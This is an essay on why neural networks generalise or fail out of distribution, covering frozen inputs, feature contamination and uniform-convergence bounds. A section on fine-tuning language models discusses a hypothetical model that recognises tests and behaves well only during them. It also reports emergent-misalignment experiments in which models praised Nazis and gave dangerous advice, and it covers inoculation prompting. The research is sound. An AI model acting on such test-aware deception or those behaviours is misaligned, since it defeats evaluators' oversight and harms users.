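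p·s₁²/λ and p·s₂²/λ

to the score. If s₁ increases, the total score rises and p falls, so feature 2 contributes less than before although nothing about it has changed. If feature 1 is three times as strong, it provides 90% of the score. If it is ten times as strong, it provides 99%.

*Gradient Starvation* proves the same effect for two weakly coupled features in a network so wide that its output is a linear function of its weights. In an experiment, an ordinary ReLU network of 500 neurons learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary well away from the points. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just fit between them, it learned a nearly straight boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved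 boundary.

Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores favors using the second feature. If the network is flexible enough to choose each photo's score separately, each score m settles where 1/(1 + e^m) = λm, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This equation is the same for every photo, so the ideal scores are all equal. A straight boundary can't produce equal scores because it gives low scores to nearby points and high scores to distant ones.

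Starvation also helps explain Malhotra and colleagues' result with marks on 90% of the photos. Once the network has learned the marks, it learns shapes mainly from the 10% of photos without them. But starvation can also be useful, and *Gradient Starvation* describes it as a possible form of regularisation. If the strongest feature remains reliable at test time, starving the others prevents overfitting. In the red-pixel puzzle, once a network classifies photos by the animal, learning any other feature would reduce its loss very little.

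### Learning features that carry no information

In all these cases, the unwanted feature helped the network during training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that ReLU networks can also learn features that are uncorrelated with the label and so seem to offer no advantage.

The data have "core" features, whose signs depend on the label, and "background" features, which do not depend on it. During training, each background feature is a random number between 0 and 1. At test time, it is between −1 and 0. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, and training uses SGD and weight decay.

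To see how a background feature gets into the weights, consider a neuron whose output counts towards "dog":

1. The core features give it positive scores on dogs and negative ones on cats. It therefore becomes active on nearly all dogs and hardly any cats.
2. An active dog photo pushes the neuron's weights towards that photo, background included, because a larger output would lower the loss. An active cat photo pushes them away.
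3. If the background feature has average μ, and the neuron is active on a share p_dog of dogs and p_cat of cats, the net push on its background weight is roughly ½(p_dog − p_cat)·μ. This is about zero at the start, when the two shares are similar, and approaches μ/2 as the neuron specialises.

Neurons that count towards "cat" go through the same process with the animals swapped, so their background weights also become positive. On training photos, the two groups' effects on the output largely cancel. But the background features still affect which neurons are active, and this matters when the background changes.

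For an illustration, let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, let s be the background, and give the network one neuron of each kind:

f = ReLU(y + b·s) − ReLU(−y + b·s).

With b = 0.8 and s = 1, a dog gets a score of 1.8. If s changes to −1, the score falls to 0.2. With b = 1.2, the same change switches off both neurons, so every photo with s = −1 gets a score of 0. The background suppresses the neurons that detect the animal in this example, but it never reverses the answer as it does in the XOR rule.

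Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss approaches zero while the loss on shifted data stays large (up to logarithmic factors). They use the hinge loss, which can be large even when the label is correct (a correct answer with a score of 0.2 has a loss of 0.8), so the theorem doesn't by itself show that the network gives wrong labels. The theorem also concerns a change in the whole background. Reversing a single background feature has little effect, because the total background weight in a neuron, though comparable to the total core weight, is divided among many features.

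Linear networks avoid this failure because their neurons never switch off. Both shares are always 1, so the pushes from dogs and cats cancel and the background weights stay near their small initial values. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the same data.

These results are compatible with the earlier proofs that gradient descent shrinks the weights of unrelated inputs, because those proofs require the unrelated inputs to average zero (for ReLU networks, at every value of the informative inputs). If μ is 0, the push in step 3 disappears. The noise inputs in Shah and colleagues' theorem also average zero, and their weights stay small. Zhang and colleagues' background features are always positive in training, so they can act as a bias in a network that has none. The extreme case is a pixel frozen at a nonzero value, which acts as a second bias.

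Subtracting the average photo before training should therefore remove most of the effect in the first layer. The effect could persist in deeper layers, because their inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons and so are never negative. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a result in the paper. In the paper's simulations, contamination also occurred with other activation functions and with optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

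The evidence from real networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 photos with red pixels unrelated to the labels, and this visibly changed the colours in pictures of the features that a ResNet learned. In another experiment, they trained new networks to reproduce the internal features of CLIP, which is unusually robust to changes in its inputs. The copies performed about as well as CLIP on the training distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the difference, since the copies would inherit the same correlations from CLIP's features. But a copy that matches CLIP on familiar photos may differ from it on unfamiliar ones for many reasons, so the result doesn't establish that contamination is the cause.

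### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If the marked pixel keeps a network from learning shapes, disrupting the pixel during training should let the network learn them. Wu and colleagues' results mostly support this. Blanking out a random patch of each training photo raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 15.6% to 61.7%, and combining this with other random distortions raised it to 79.7%.

Adversarial training, which alters each training photo slightly in whatever way most misleads the network, allows a more precise test. When each colour value could change by at most 8/255, accuracy was only 11.1%, because such small changes can't erase a mark. When Wu and colleagues instead limited the total Euclidean size of the alteration to 0.5, 1 and 2, accuracy was 43.3%, 50.3% and 73.7%. Changing a pixel to the opposite extreme colour has a size of √3, or about 1.73, so only the limit of 2 is enough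 to replace any mark completely. Accuracy at that limit was close to the 73.5% from the same training on unmarked photos.

Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters that detect edges but blur very fine detail. The network stopped depending on the single pixel, but its accuracy on ordinary photos fell from around 95% to around 70%.

Researchers have used ensembles to test whether the complex features are unavailable to networks or merely unused. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't help on Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, because all of them relied on the same simple feature. Morwani and colleagues trained a second network after removing the directions that the first one used. On b-Imagenette, when two networks were trained independently, the less accurate one also made about 96% of the other's mistakes. When two were trained in sequence,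 the figure was about 79%. Averaging the sequential pair also gave better accuracy on inputs with added noise. Teney and colleagues proposed a related method, which trains several networks while discouraging them from responding to the same changes in the input. These methods produce alternative networks, but the training data still can't determine which one will be right after the shift.

Larger learning rates seem to make networks more robust to a spurious feature when some training images contradict it. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, report this for a wide range of networks and datasets. In two of their datasets, the spurious feature points to the wrong label in 2.5% of training images. They attribute much of the benefit to the network's confident wrong predictions on such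 images.

The formula for the pull suggests why this could work. If the score is 5 for images that agree with the spurious feature and −5 for those that contradict it, the 2.5% that contradict it pull on the weights almost four times as strongly as the 97.5% that agree. The formula may also explain why Shah and colleagues found no improvement when they searched over learning rates. The exceptions in their noisy dataset all lay close to zero on the simple feature, so a network using that feature would be unsure about them rather than confidently wrong.

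Invariant risk minimization can reject a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label changes between training environments. It doesn't directly address feature contamination, because the background features are unrelated to the label in every environment. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which no method designed for OOD generalisation significantly outperformed ordinary training.

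### What separates success from failure

The cases differ in the average push on a pixel's weight and in what happens when the pixel later changes. The table assumes the simple ReLU network described above, small initial weights, and an animal that the network can recognise without the pixel.

| Pixel during training | Push on its weight | When the pixel changes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 0 | None | Little effect, from the leftover initial weight |
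| Frozen at another value c | c times the push on a bias | Like a change in the bias, usually small for one pixel |
| Unrelated, average 0 | Usually towards zero | Little effect |
| Unrelated, average not 0 | Grows as neurons specialise | Little effect alone, but neurons can switch off if many such inputs change together |
| Predicts the label | Strong from the first steps | The answer can follow the pixel, even if it is always wrong |

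When a pixel predicts the label, whether the network relies on it depends on how quickly the network can learn to recognize the animal instead and on how many training photos clearly contradict the pixel. If none do, the loss can reach zero without the network learning anything about the animal.

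## Features held constant when language models are fine-tuned

Most of the networks described so far began training with random weights. A language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, is usually trained in at least two stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text gives it most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning then adjusts its weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning often holds many features constant. Every example may concern the same subject, or begin with the same system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the user's message. These features change when people use the model afterwards, much as the red pixel turned yellow.

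### "This is a test" as a frozen feature

Aaronson argued that AI alignment is a problem of OOD generalisation because companies can learn so little from testing their models. Any model that a reputable company releases will presumably have professed good intentions and refused to help with biological weapons during testing. It may continue to do so after release, or it may recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The test results would be the same either way, and Aaronson asks how anyone could begin to distinguish these possibilities without theorems about how models behave on prompts unlike those in their training data.

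In the puzzle's terms, y is 0 during training and testing and 1 after release. The rules "behave well" and "behave well if y is 0" fit the training and test results equally well, however many tests are run.

The analogy with a frozen pixel doesn't explain why a network would ignore y. A frozen pixel usually does little harm because its weights start small and random. No single input marks a conversation as a test, but a capable model can use what it learned about tests in pretraining to infer that it is one from the wording or an implausible scenario. The weights involved are therefore already trained and in use.

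Whether a conversation is a test may also matter to the task. A model that recognises a fictional exercise can be right to answer differently than it would in a real emergency. If a model has aims that conflict with its developers', behaving well during tests serves those aims. It then needs no separate instruction to switch its behaviour, because the switch follows from its aims and its inference about whether it is being tested, so there is no clear counterpart here to the 22 extra bits that counted against the XOR rule.

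A preference for simple solutions could even make misalignment more likely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine two regions of weight space, one with a simple but misaligned solution and the other with a complex but aligned one. With few examples, the Bayesian formula described earlier can favour the misaligned solution, though it is only a hypothesis that SGD does the same.

### Training on a single subject

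In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it misbehave on other subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. In the training data, users ask for help with Python code, and the assistant always supplies code with unrequested security flaws, without warning the users. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 misbehave on questions unrelated to code. They praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

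Every training example was a coding task, so the type of task was a frozen feature. The rules "misbehave" and "misbehave when writing code" fit the data equally well, and the models learned something closer to the first. They largely ignored the frozen feature, as we'd want an image classifier to do, but here the result is harmful.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear when the code was secure or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared secure and insecure code in four models, including the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and found that insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result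 highly unexpected, which is a reason to doubt that a preference for simple rules predicts all this.

The subject of conversation is no longer constant if developers add harmless conversations about other subjects to the training data. The data then contain counterexamples to "always misbehave", and the subject predicts the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on such mixtures and asked them eight open-ended questions, with and without a system prompt that told them to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

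| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | No system prompt | Python system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six fine-tuned models showed significant misalignment. That model, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, had a misalignment rate of 18% ± 8 percentage points.

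Another of Dubiński and colleagues' datasets consists entirely of recipes, which contain a poisonous ingredient if and only if they contain fish. After training on a version in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?" When the question specified the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. None of these prompts asks for a recipe, so the misbehaviour depended on the feature that had varied in training (fish or no fish) but did not require the feature that had been constant (being a recipe). The rates are low, but the distinction between frozen and informative features would predict this pattern.

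### Narrow and general solutions

Soligo and colleagues followed up the original discovery by comparing the general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, with a narrow one confined to the training subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the general solution was much easier to achieve, by measures of efficiency and stability.

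Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. A run with the same or lower training loss but better alignment on other subjects would have suggested a narrower solution. They found no meaningful example, and the largest differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers. A narrow solution may still exist, but changing the learning-rate schedule didn't lead to one in this setting.

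Their other experiments suggest that bad behaviour may spread because the model loses some of its earlier training in good behaviour, rather than because it extends bad behaviour from one subject to the rest. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from the website Stack Overflow, even the most upvoted caused broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps on harmless text written by humans.

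Such losses probably explain part of the effect, but they can't easily explain why insecure code causes so much more misalignment than secure code. In seven training runs by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 stayed close to 0% misaligned after fine-tuning on secure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on a few correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when they came from a different domain than the original bad ones.

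### A constant instruction

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. Developers train the model on examples with an added instruction to show the trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams published the idea at about the same time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to a set of maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples, with "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When asked general questions without that instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

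The subject (always maths) and the instruction were both constant in this training run. The model also wrote in capitals on other subjects, so it ignored the subject, but whether it used Spanish depended on the instruction. Being constant in training therefore can't determine whether a model uses a feature.

Tan and colleagues also tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheat on a task's scoring, and expressions of unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction substantially reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour.

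Dubiński and colleagues studied a stranger example, in which the training data include 90 personal questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in that format. They then fine-tuned ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction at test time, four never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. One run failed, and they excluded it from the remaining analysis. With the instruction restored, the other models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

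Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used smaller open models in *Inoculation Prompting* (the two papers share a main title but have different subtitles). In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews where any review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, then reversed this relationship at test time. An instruction describing the pattern during training prevented most of the accuracy loss that the spurious feature would otherwise have caused. Instructions describing the same pattern for food or shoe size, instead of ambiance, worked much worse.

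### What the model already associates with an instruction

The instructions about food and shoe size are revealing because they were just as constant as the one about ambiance. Tan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with models fine-tuned on insecure code. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording, but no mention of errors, did not, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols. The placebo and the symbols affected the models much as the red pixel affects an image classifier.

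The proposed explanation is that an instruction works if the model already associates it with the trait. The model then predicts the trait whenever the instruction is present, so its errors on the training examples are smaller and training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general.

Tan and colleagues tested whether prior associations matter by creating them artificially. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with one of these sentences before every example. "You are Bob." reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice." reduced the learning of capitals, but less than the explicit instruction did. The names have no natural connection with Spanish or capitals, so this is good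 evidence that prior associations matter, though the weaker result for Alice remains unexplained.

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the trait before fine-tuning and compared this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

| Trait in the training data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
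| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

A fifth case, a Qwen 2 model without instruction training, was an exception. None of the instructions made it cheat on coding tests before fine-tuning, but they still reduced cheating afterward. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often fail to produce the trait in the original model, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

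These cases don't necessarily contradict the explanation. Suppose an instruction raises the probability of a bad answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand. A test with a hundred samples would probably miss this, but the increase removes two-thirds of the loss on that answer, since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. This example doesn't establish whether that happened in the experiments.

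### A formula for a pretrained start

The earlier derivation for frozen inputs shows how prior knowledge matters, at least in a linear model. (The calculation is original, but Wichers and colleagues reached the same formula from different assumptions.) Let b be the strength of a trait without an instruction, and b + c·w its strength with the instruction, where c is the size of the input that represents the instruction and w is the weight connecting that input to the trait. Fine-tuning always includes the instruction and brings the trait's strength to some target t.

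As before, w moves c times as far as b. If pretraining left the values b₀ and w₀, the strength without the instruction ends up at

b₀ + (t − b₀ − c·w₀) / (1 + c²).

When b₀ = 0, t = 100 and c = 0.3, the strength of the trait without the instruction after fine-tuning depends on w₀. If the instruction has no prior connection to the trait, w₀ is 0 and the strength is 92. If the instruction already produces a strength of 90 before fine-tuning, the strength without it afterwards is only 9. With the instruction present, the fine-tuned model shows the trait at a strength of 100 in both cases. A randomly initialised network has no large, meaningful w₀, so only the first case applies to it.

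The same model suggests why narrow solutions are hard to reach. To produce the trait only when the constant feature is present, training would have to leave b unchanged and change w by about 333. Changing only b would require a change of 100. Gradient descent finds the nearest solution in this model, and that solution mostly changes b.

Wichers and colleagues use k for the share of training's effect that remains when the instruction is absent. Here, k is 1/(1 + c²). They estimated k in GPT-4.1 mini for 32 combinations of training data, instruction and trait, and found values consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large effects. The formula also accounts for an experiment that failed. They trained the model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful, so that it would learn only the empathy. But the instruction also made the original model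 more empathetic, and the fine-tuned model learned neither trait well. Wichers and colleagues describe their theory as a sketch. It assumes that training reaches its target exactly, and k has to be estimated from experiments.

A real model's response also depends on more than whether an instruction is present or absent. In Dubiński and colleagues' Hitler experiment, the persona often returned under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did 90% of the time. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied misbehaviour to an invented word. The strongest of three related cues raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on questions like those in training, and negating the original instruction often still triggered misalignment.

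*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Prompts that brought the trait back more strongly also put the model into internal states closer to those it had during training. The similarity of internal states predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, but the evidence is only correlational. If this holds up, the model learned to show the trait roughly when a situation resembles training, rather than when someone asks for the trait.

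Such a model can pass standard tests without any intention to deceive, because the tests don't resemble its training data. On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions when instructed to do so. When they gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

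The theorems discussed earlier don't cover these cases. The relation between changes in w and b holds from any starting point, but the conclusion that a frozen input does little harm depends on the starting weights being small and random. The minimum-degree proofs also assume particular starting weights that a pretrained network doesn't have.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses fine-tuning that starts from an aligned model. It assumes that the aligned model's answers follow an ideal distribution exactly, and proves that the loss of alignment then equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the answer distributions of the aligned and fine-tuned models. For small changes in the weights, this loss is approximately quadratic in those changes, so it depends on how far and in which direction the weights move. This result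 doesn't determine whether the new behaviour will depend on a subject or instruction that stayed the same throughout fine-tuning. None of the works discussed here proves a theorem that determines this for a pretrained language model.

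## What such theorems explain

A theorem about training might explain why a network trained on photos with a red corner gives nearly the same answers when the corner turns yellow. Whether those answers are right also depends on the world. In the swapped world, where a yellow corner reverses the correct labels, the same network gets every yellow-corner photo wrong. To explain the network's success in the real world, we also need the fact that real corners don't influence which animal is in the photo. Someone who has only seen red corners may also want a justification for expecting success, which an explanation of what training does to the weights doesn't provide.

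### Five tests

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, listed what a bound on ordinary, same-distribution error would have to do to explain deep learning. It should be small and apply to the network that SGD actually learned. It should also vary as the real error does with the network's width and depth, the share of random labels and the number of training examples. No bound they knew of did all of this. When they trained five-layer networks on MNIST one image at a time, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43) with the number m of images, but leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as many images, the error is then 2.7 times smaller and the bound at least 4.8 times larger. (The bounds behaved better with larger batches.)

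For a frozen pixel, we can ask similar questions of any proposed explanation:

1. Are its premises true of the networks people train?
2. Is it informative at realistic sizes, or does the bound exceed 100% for any number of photos that anyone has?
3. Does it cover the training algorithm, or only an idealised learner?
4. Does it separate success from failure? Networks ignore a frozen pixel but not a curtain that predicts the label, so an argument that applies equally to both must be wrong.
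5. Does it predict something that nobody used in constructing it?

### The limits of uniform convergence

The classical theorems rely on uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability over the training sample, training error and true error are close for every rule in the class at once. The classes of rules that modern networks can represent are far too rich for this. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example where uniform convergence fails even when the class is restricted to rules that the algorithm might learn.

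Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than m. The signal is 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which makes its signal weights 2m·u and its noise weights the sum of y times the noise over the training examples. Its scores are then as follows (the arithmetic comes from their formulas):

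- On a new example, 4y from the signal, plus a random term of typical size 32√(m/D).
- On a training example, about 4y + 32y = 36y, because the noise weights include that example's own noise.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, about 4y − 32y = −28y.

With a thousand examples and a million noise coordinates, the random term is typically about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new examples but every reversed training example.

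Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set was just as likely to occur as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small share of unlucky samples, but at least one sample and its reversal will both remain. The rule learned from that sample has almost no true error but 100% error on the reversed sample. The bound must be at least as large as this gap, so it is nearly vacuous even though every rule in the reduced class has almost no true error.

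They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every altered point, even though its error on new points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that SGD generally learns a simple large-scale rule plus tiny fluctuations specific to the training set.

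Their result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and it doesn't rule out that uniform convergence works with weight decay. The rule that makes two-sided bounds fail has low true error but high training error on some other sample, which is harmless. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) examines this first limitation in linear regression with many junk inputs and noise of variance σ². The best possible error is σ², but for many algorithms that achieve it in the limit, any two-sided bound is at least 3σ². Uniform convergence does work there if it covers only rules that have small weights *and* fit the training data exactly; neither condition is enough alone. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) continues this approach to rules with no training error.

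*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) uses a surrogate, a second rule that behaves much like the learned one but belongs to a class where uniform convergence holds. In linear regression, the surrogate is the rule that the same algorithm would have learned from labels without noise. The paper bounds the surrogate's error by uniform convergence and handles the difference between the two rules separately. It therefore seems right to say that uniform convergence explains part of the result, since, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain how well one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

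### Is the sparse-rule theorem exposed?

The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues also applies to every rule that fits the training data, but it limits test error only for rules with no training errors. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the rule learned from the original sample fails on the reversed one, so a theorem of this form does not cover that rule paired with the reversed sample. The theorem also requires a sample large enough for the VC dimension of the class, and the sample in their example is too small. Their argument therefore does not apply to this theorem.

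The theorem is more vulnerable to Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture. Their classifier has a nonzero weight on each of the million noise coordinates, so it uses all of them by the theorem's definition, and a thousand examples are far too few for a useful bound. Deleting the noise weights gives a sparse rule with a good bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter note that a bound for the edited classifier doesn't fully explain why the original works. The leftover green weights in a photo network pose the same problem.

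A surrogate would help here. Let h be the trained network and h̃ the same network with its green weights for the top-left pixel set to 0. Then

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h̃) + Q[h ≠ h̃].

The green channel is 0 in every training photo, so h̃ fits the training data whenever h does, and the sparse-rule theorem can bound the test error of h̃. The last term of the inequality is the probability that the leftover weights change the answer on a test photo. It should be close to 0 for small random weights, and it is 100% for the XOR rule. The inequality follows directly from the definitions and isn't a published result. Unlike the original theorem, it distinguishes harmless weights from harmful ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of photos required.

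That number is reasonable for very sparse rules. With 150,528 yes-or-no inputs and rules that use at most two of them, the finite-class bound requires about 3,050 examples for 1% error with 99% confidence. For linear rules on ten colour channels, the VC bound for sparse rules and the 1989 formula together require about ten million photos, and a cat detector needs many more than ten channels.

### How the explanations score

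Here "simplicity priors" means both the weighted vote over short descriptions and the distribution of functions under random weights.

| Test | Sparse-rule theorem | Frozen-weight derivation | Minimum-degree theorem | Simplicity priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True premises | No: leftover weights make a network use every input | Yes for a pixel with its own weights, frozen at 0; no for convolution | No: the first layer stays random and only a few inputs matter | Doubtful: SGD resembles random sampling on familiar images, but not on dead pixels |
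| Informative at real sizes | Only for rules on a handful of inputs | Yes: the equation is exact, though the leftover weights' effect is an estimate | Partly: the theorem is a limit, but one activation has an exact formula | No: nobody knows the total weight of the rules that fit |
| Covers the algorithm | No: training might not find a sparse rule | Yes, including SGD and Adam | Only for random features and some linear networks | No: the guarantee needs an ideal learner |
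| Separates success from failure | Partly: it excludes rules that use a changed pixel, including harmless ones | Yes: a predictive pixel gets a strong gradient, a pixel frozen at 0 gets none | Partly: it fits failures on withheld products, but not the causal transformer's leaks | Partly: they favour the curtain rule, as networks do, but miss the Bayesian average's failures |
| New prediction | Weak: sparser census classifiers transferred better, but nobody checked the theorem's condition | Yes: smaller initial weights usually made networks more robust | Yes: networks trained on short parity problems learned low-degree substitutes | Yes for when networks switch features, but not for frozen pixels |

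In the census experiment, Aaronson and colleagues measured how much the distribution of each column shifted separately. But the theorem's condition concerns the joint distribution of all the columns that the learned and true rules use, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses.

The frozen-weight derivation is the most successful explanation, largely because its scope is so narrow. It explains, without any notion of simplicity, why a fully connected network has no tendency to learn the XOR rule for a pixel that is always 0. It doesn't explain why leaving out the pixel is enough for good performance on new photos, which the sparse-rule theorem is meant to address. Together, the two would come close to an explanation if the theorem allowed small weights and required fewer photos.

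### Simple classes and simple rules

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that many current explanations of deep learning borrow authority from an older theory that doesn't support them. Their paper, a preliminary version dated August 2026, concerns generalisation within one distribution. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the classical theory, simplicity belongs to a *class* of rules, and theorems tie a low VC dimension to a small gap between training and true error. The individual rules may be as complicated as you like. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but the class has infinite VC dimension.
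2. Networks don't have a simple class. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit random labels almost perfectly. Networks can also generalise well after fitting noisy data exactly. If even the best rule has error q, such a network has a gap of at least q, however large the sample, so no useful bound on the gap can exist.
3. Newer accounts therefore suppose that training picks a simple *rule* from a complex class, where simple means small weights, smoothness or a short description.
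4. No known theorem connects any of these properties of a single rule to low error. Calling the preference "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look like an established principle.

Some existing bounds are candidates for the missing theorem. One kind depends on the size of the learned network's weights, but the proofs cover the class of all networks with weights that small. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the individual network, but they are tight only if the prior happens to favour rules that fit the data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues count this as another assumption about the problem.

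The sparse-rule theorem is a partial exception when the distribution shifts. The size of the class determines how many examples the learner needs, but the changes a learned rule can withstand depend on the inputs that rule uses. If two rules in the class fit the data and one uses only some of the other's inputs, the theorem covers the rule with fewer inputs on every test distribution where it covers the other. This is a proven connection between a single rule's simplicity and its error, but the proof takes the list of inputs as given. In the swapped world, the true rule itself uses the pixel, so the theorem covers neither x nor the XOR rule once the pixel changes.

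Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to close the gap but endorse none. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the corresponding claim about the world hard to believe in such a general form, and observe that we can't explain the success of machine learning by an assumption whose only support is that success.

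A second reply is that people make their *data* simple through how they collect, sort and label it. This explains the red pixel example well, because the people who label the photos look at the animal, not the corner, so the right rule ignores the pixel. It works less well for text from the internet, which nobody arranged for the purpose.

The most cautious reply is to defend a particular bias for a particular kind of data. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have a distinctive statistical structure that deep networks are good at finding. Teney and colleagues report that the usual simplicity bias suits image classification but not learning from tabular data. This is probably the most promising way to explain actual networks, though it means giving up on a general principle.

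### Simple in which language?

Goodman's objection is that a rule can be simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example showing that appealing to simple classes of functions doesn't avoid this objection. Take the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and suppose an unknown function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The function x fits, and predicts 0 for the input 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, but predicts 9. The first function belongs to the class of all functions ax + b, which has 361 members. The second belongs to the class of all functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which also has 361. The two classes are equally safe from overfitting, and classical theory gives no reason to choose one over the other.

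The objection has two premises: the green and grue vocabularies can each define the other, and the evidence so far fits both. Philosophers have mostly accepted both premises and looked for some other difference between the vocabularies. Each proposal needs a further premise to connect that difference with the future.

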